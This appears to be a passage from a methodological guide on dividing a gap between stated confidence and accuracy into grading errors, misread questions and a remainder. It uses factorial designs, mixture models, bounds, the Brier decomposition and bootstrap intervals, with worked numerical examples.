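Removing or rescoring answers works for faults that the evaluator can find in individual answers. A misread confidence scale may affect every answer a little, so the evaluator has to change the scale and see what happens. A *factorial experiment* changes the scale and the question wording together, testing every combination. With two wordings and two scales there are four versions, each for a different random group. The gaps, after regrading, might be:

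| | Original scale | Explained scale |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Clearer wording | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Clearer wording removes 4.0 points with the original scale and 2.5 with the explained one, an average of 3.25. Explaining the scale removes 3.0 points with the original wording and 1.5 with the clearer wording, an average of 2.25. These averages and the remaining 6.5 points add up to the 12-point gap. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made gives the same results.

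If the evaluator had tested each change alone, the two effects would have added up to 7 points, but together the changes remove only 5.5. Perhaps people who get a careful explanation of the scale also read the questions more carefully. Establishing an overlap like this takes many answers, because with four groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference between the two wording effects is twice that of their average.

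Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a much larger interaction. They kept the answers of five open models fixed and varied how they measured confidence and correctness, then compared the ECE of stated confidence with the ECE of token probabilities. Switching from a looser grading rule to exact matching changed the difference between the two ECEs by 0.181 on average when they read the token probabilities after a bare question, but by only 0.005 when they read them after the prompt that had produced the answer.

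The reason is that ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. After a bare question, token probabilities were mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it. Stricter grading lowered accuracy by about 11 points, which brought it closer to the token probabilities and further from the stated confidence. After the full prompt, both measures were above accuracy, so stricter grading increased the ECE of both. An evaluator who tested the grading rule in only one setting would have concluded either that it mattered a great deal or that it hardly mattered.

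A factorial experiment is the best choice when the evaluator can still collect data, and it is cheap to run with language models. If the evaluator can test only a few versions, more of them should probably vary the confidence request than the question prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) changed the two separately and found that models' ratings were steadier when the question prompt changed (0.986 on its robustness score) than when the confidence request did (0.913).

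### When nobody can tell who misread the question

Sometimes the evaluator knows that some people misread a question but can't identify them. A *mixture model* treats the answers as coming from two groups and estimates the size of each. If $\pi$ is the share of misreaders, then for any answer

$$P(\text{answer}) = \pi\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{misread}) + (1-\pi)\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{read as meant})$$

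Suppose 60% of people who misread the question about the world's tallest mountain by measuring from the base write "Mauna Kea", compared with 2% of those who measure from sea level. If 8% of all answers are "Mauna Kea", then the share of misreaders, $\pi$, is about 10%, and someone who gave that answer has a 78% chance of being a misreader. The evaluator can then give each "Mauna Kea" answer a weight of 22% when calculating the gap, instead of counting it fully or deleting it.

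The evaluator could get the 60% and the 2% by asking two new groups explicit versions of the question. Without such groups, the model has to estimate everything at once from the pattern of answers, so the result depends on assumptions about what each group's answers look like. *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection* tested this with simulated survey data. When careless people answered more consistently than the model assumed, it estimated their share at 7.5% when it was really 5%, and at 18.6% when it was really 15%. The paper calls this good enough for a rough estimate. But in the 1,000-answer example, estimating 75 misread answers instead of 50, with the same confidence and accuracy, would lower the remainder from 8.4 points to 6.5.

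The data must also include something that misreading produces and ignorance doesn't, such as the answer "Mauna Kea". If the data show only that someone wrote 90% and was wrong, the model can't distinguish misreaders from overconfident people, and its estimate of how many there are of each depends entirely on its assumptions. A similar problem arises in evaluating medical tests when nobody knows the patients' true condition. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that different models can fit the data equally well and still give very different estimates, so researchers should report the results of several.

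*Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, a study of people with a language disorder, modeled responses as a mixture of real reading and guessing. Excluding everyone who did badly on easy questions would have been simpler, but it could have thrown away good data and made groups hard to compare. Exclusion is a worse choice in a confidence evaluation, where the gap is the difference between confidence and accuracy. Dropping people with low scores raises average accuracy, which shrinks the gap even if everyone understood the task.

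### When only some misreadings can be identified

If the evaluator can classify most answers but not all of them, they can calculate upper and lower bounds instead of guessing about the rest. Suppose 40 people in the example can't say how they understood a second question. Their mean confidence was 85% for right and wrong answers alike, and 12 of them were right.

The remainder would be smallest if exactly the 28 people who got it wrong had misread it. Removing their answers gives 6.1 points. The remainder would be largest, at 8.7 points, if exactly the 12 who got it right had misread it. If the evaluator has classified the other answers correctly, the true remainder is between these values.

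The upper limit is far-fetched, because misreading a question rarely makes people more likely to be right. If the evaluator assumes it didn't here, the upper limit falls to 8.4. If the evaluator also has grounds to think that at most half of the 40 misread the question, the lower limit rises to 6.8.

The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski developed this approach for experiments with missing results. *Addressing missing data in randomized clinical trials* notes that their bounds are often too wide to be useful, and that a further assumption can narrow them. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* narrows them by limiting the share of problem cases. In its running example, the bounds on an effect of about 0.17 are 0 and 0.33 before this limit is applied. Bounds are therefore most useful when few answers are unclear. If half the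 answers were unclear, the evaluator would do better to reword the questions and ask them again.

### What Murphy's decomposition separates

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it has three parts, which *How to measure metacognition* describes as outcome variance plus calibration minus resolution. With the definitions in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, this is

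$$\text{Brier score} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(s_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers at confidence level $s_k$, $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of them that are right, and $\bar{o}$ is overall accuracy. The second term is a squared version of calibration error. The last term, *resolution*, measures discrimination, or how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Someone who always states their overall accuracy has perfect calibration and no resolution, while someone who says 0% for every right answer and 100% for every wrong one has very poor calibration and perfect resolution.

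Like ECE, the decomposition uses only the stated confidence and the marks, so it does not divide the gap by cause. To see how other faults affect it, suppose that 800 of the 1,000 answers were given at 90% confidence, of which 600 were marked right, and the other 200 at 65%, of which 100 were marked right. Suppose also that all the grading errors and misread answers were among those given at 90%.

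| | As first graded | After regrading and removing the misread question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| Calibration | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Resolution | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.223 | 0.171 |

All three parts changed even though the respondents' beliefs stayed the same. The faults had added to the calibration error. They had also cut resolution almost in half, which made the respondents look worse than they were at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

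*V-ECE* (2026) also splits calibration error exactly, into overconfident and underconfident parts. It gives the direction of the error at each confidence level, but direction alone doesn't identify the cause, because a misread question can push confidence the same way as a mistaken belief.

### Three ways to get the division wrong

The most tempting mistake is to look through the wrong answers and drop those that could have come from a misreading. After regrading, the example has 270 wrong answers. Removing any 50 of them with average confidence lowers the gap from 12 points to 8.2, even if there were no misreadings.

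Checking only the answers marked wrong is a related mistake, as it is when auditing a sample of grades. If 2% of the 700 answers marked right in the example were wrong, the share of the gap attributed to grading would fall from 3.0 points to 1.6.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this mistake *discrepant resolution*. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test to settle only the cases where the first two disagree. In the FDA's example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Settling the nine disagreements raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on, and the new test was right about only 96.4% of all patients. Even replacing the third test with a coin flip would have raised the apparent agreement, because the procedure can only turn disagreements into agreements. Hawkins,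 Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommend also retesting at least some of the cases where the two tests agree.

The third mistake is to call the remainder belief miscalibration. The 8.4 points left in the example include everything the evaluator didn't check or failed to find, such as misuse of the scale, noise in the ratings and an unrepresentative choice of questions. Economists have long argued about the same problem in studies of pay. After they allow for education and experience, part of the difference between two groups' pay remains, and people often call it discrimination, although it also reflects anything else the study didn't measure.

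The remainder can also be too small, for instance if modest respondents wrote numbers below their beliefs.

### Rules to set in advance

The evaluator can avoid much of this by writing down the rules before seeing any results. The rules should define a misreading, for example as a restatement whose right answer differs from that of the intended question. People who don't know the marks or the stated confidence should apply this definition to both right and wrong answers. The rules should also specify how to handle unclear cases. For medical tests, the FDA advises against discarding unclear results and suggests doing the calculation twice, counting them one way and then the other.

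If someone later notices a new kind of misreading, as often happens, the evaluator can still report a second division that includes it, labelled as post hoc.

### How uncertain the shares are

The evaluator can estimate each share's sampling error with a *bootstrap*. A computer draws 1,000 answers at random from the original 1,000, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and repeats the whole division on the new sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each share gives its interval. In the example, the intervals would be roughly 1.9 to 4.1 points for grading errors, 2.5 to 4.6 for misreading and 5.8 to 11.0 for the remainder. These intervals are much wider than the difference between the two orders.

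Each bootstrap draw should recalculate the gap before and after a correction from the same answers, as Kim and Kang did when they compared ways of measuring confidence. Because the same answers produced both gaps, most of the sampling error cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other. Separate intervals for the gaps of 15 and 12 points would overlap, which could hide a clear difference made by regrading. If the evaluator rechecked only a sample of the grades, the bootstrap should also redraw that sample separately, as Fiedler does for AI graders.

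These intervals treat every answer as independent. In the example, all 50 misread answers came from one question, so the evaluator has seen only one misreading. If the bootstrap draws whole questions instead, about 36% of the resamples will omit the misread question, and 26% will include it at least twice. The interval for misreading then starts at zero and extends to more than twice the original share. Treating answers as independent is right for describing these 20 questions, but drawing whole questions is better for predicting results on new questions by the same writer.

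### What to report

Kim and Kang's checklist for comparing confidence measures includes the full prompt and the grading rule. The FDA asks for a complete account of how many subjects researchers planned to test, tested, analysed and left out. A report that divides a confidence gap needs both kinds of information, and should state:

- the original gap, with the number of answers, mean confidence and accuracy
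- the exact questions, confidence request and grading rule
- how many answers the evaluator checked for each fault, how they were chosen, and what the checkers could see
- how many answers the evaluator regraded, rescored or removed, with their mean confidence and the number right before and after
- which rules the evaluator set before seeing the results
- each cause's share, with its sampling error and how much it depends on the order
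- the remainder, with a list of the faults that nobody checked for
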